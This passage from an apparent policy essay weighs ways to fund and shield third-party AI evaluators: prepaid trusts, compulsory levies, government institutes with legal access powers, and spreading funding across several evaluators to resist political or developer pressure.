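Developers could instead pay several years of funding in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content. It put $130 million for the first six years into a trust and could not withdraw it. This protected the Board from retaliation over a single decision, but the Board still relies on Meta for later funding. An AI fund with the same design would be most vulnerable when its contributions came up for renewal.

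Companies cannot choose to stop paying a compulsory levy, but the levy makes the fund depend on politicians. Under the proposal, a public body would approve the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The SEC recently cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its members, which shows how much power this arrangement gives a government. The *Key Institutional Considerations* paper suggests that a nonprofit could approve and oversee evaluators, like the American organisation that accredits engineering degrees. A nonprofit would be more independent of politicians, but it could not compel developers to pay unless the law gave it that power. Legislators could reduce the political risk by writing the fee formula into law, so that an official could not cut off the fund's money by rejecting its budget.

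Premise 5 is mostly right about AI for now, because no fund pays evaluators on a large scale and no law makes developers admit evaluators they did not choose. It is much weaker as a claim about what is possible, because Gujarat replaced clients' fees without losing coverage, and doing the same for AI would cost little compared with what developers spend.

### Government evaluators

A government can also employ the evaluators itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than the $50 million in the illustration, and no developer can punish it by cancelling a fee. Companies could still bear the cost through fees like those American drug companies have paid since 1992 to help fund the FDA's reviews of their products.

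Public money does not guarantee access, though. OpenAI voluntarily gave the British and American institutes access to an unreleased model, as it did for private evaluators. Government evaluators would depend far less on developers' goodwill if they had a legal power to enter and obtain documents, like the one India gives its pollution auditors. That power would also make security more important, since one careless agency could expose the secrets of several developers.

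Government evaluators can also be weak. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its own inspectors seemed to be failing. AI agencies have trouble matching private salaries, so even with legal access to documents, they might have too few staff who can interpret them.

Political pressure is another danger. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). The story relied on unnamed sources, and informal reporting does not prove that anyone changed a finding. But the White House negotiated the September accord with six AI companies and has an interest in its success, so a centre that answers to the White House may hesitate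 to say that one of those companies is failing.

This influence could also reach private evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license them and the centre would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Even a private evaluator with no financial ties to developers could then depend on the government for its licence and methods.

Spreading the money among several sources would make such control harder. The British institute already helps fund METR, which also has private donors. If a compulsory fund paid other evaluators, and each had its own legal right of access, no single government, donor or developer could easily stop all of them from reporting a problem. Some of their work would overlap, which would cost more but let them check one another, as the colleges did in Gujarat.
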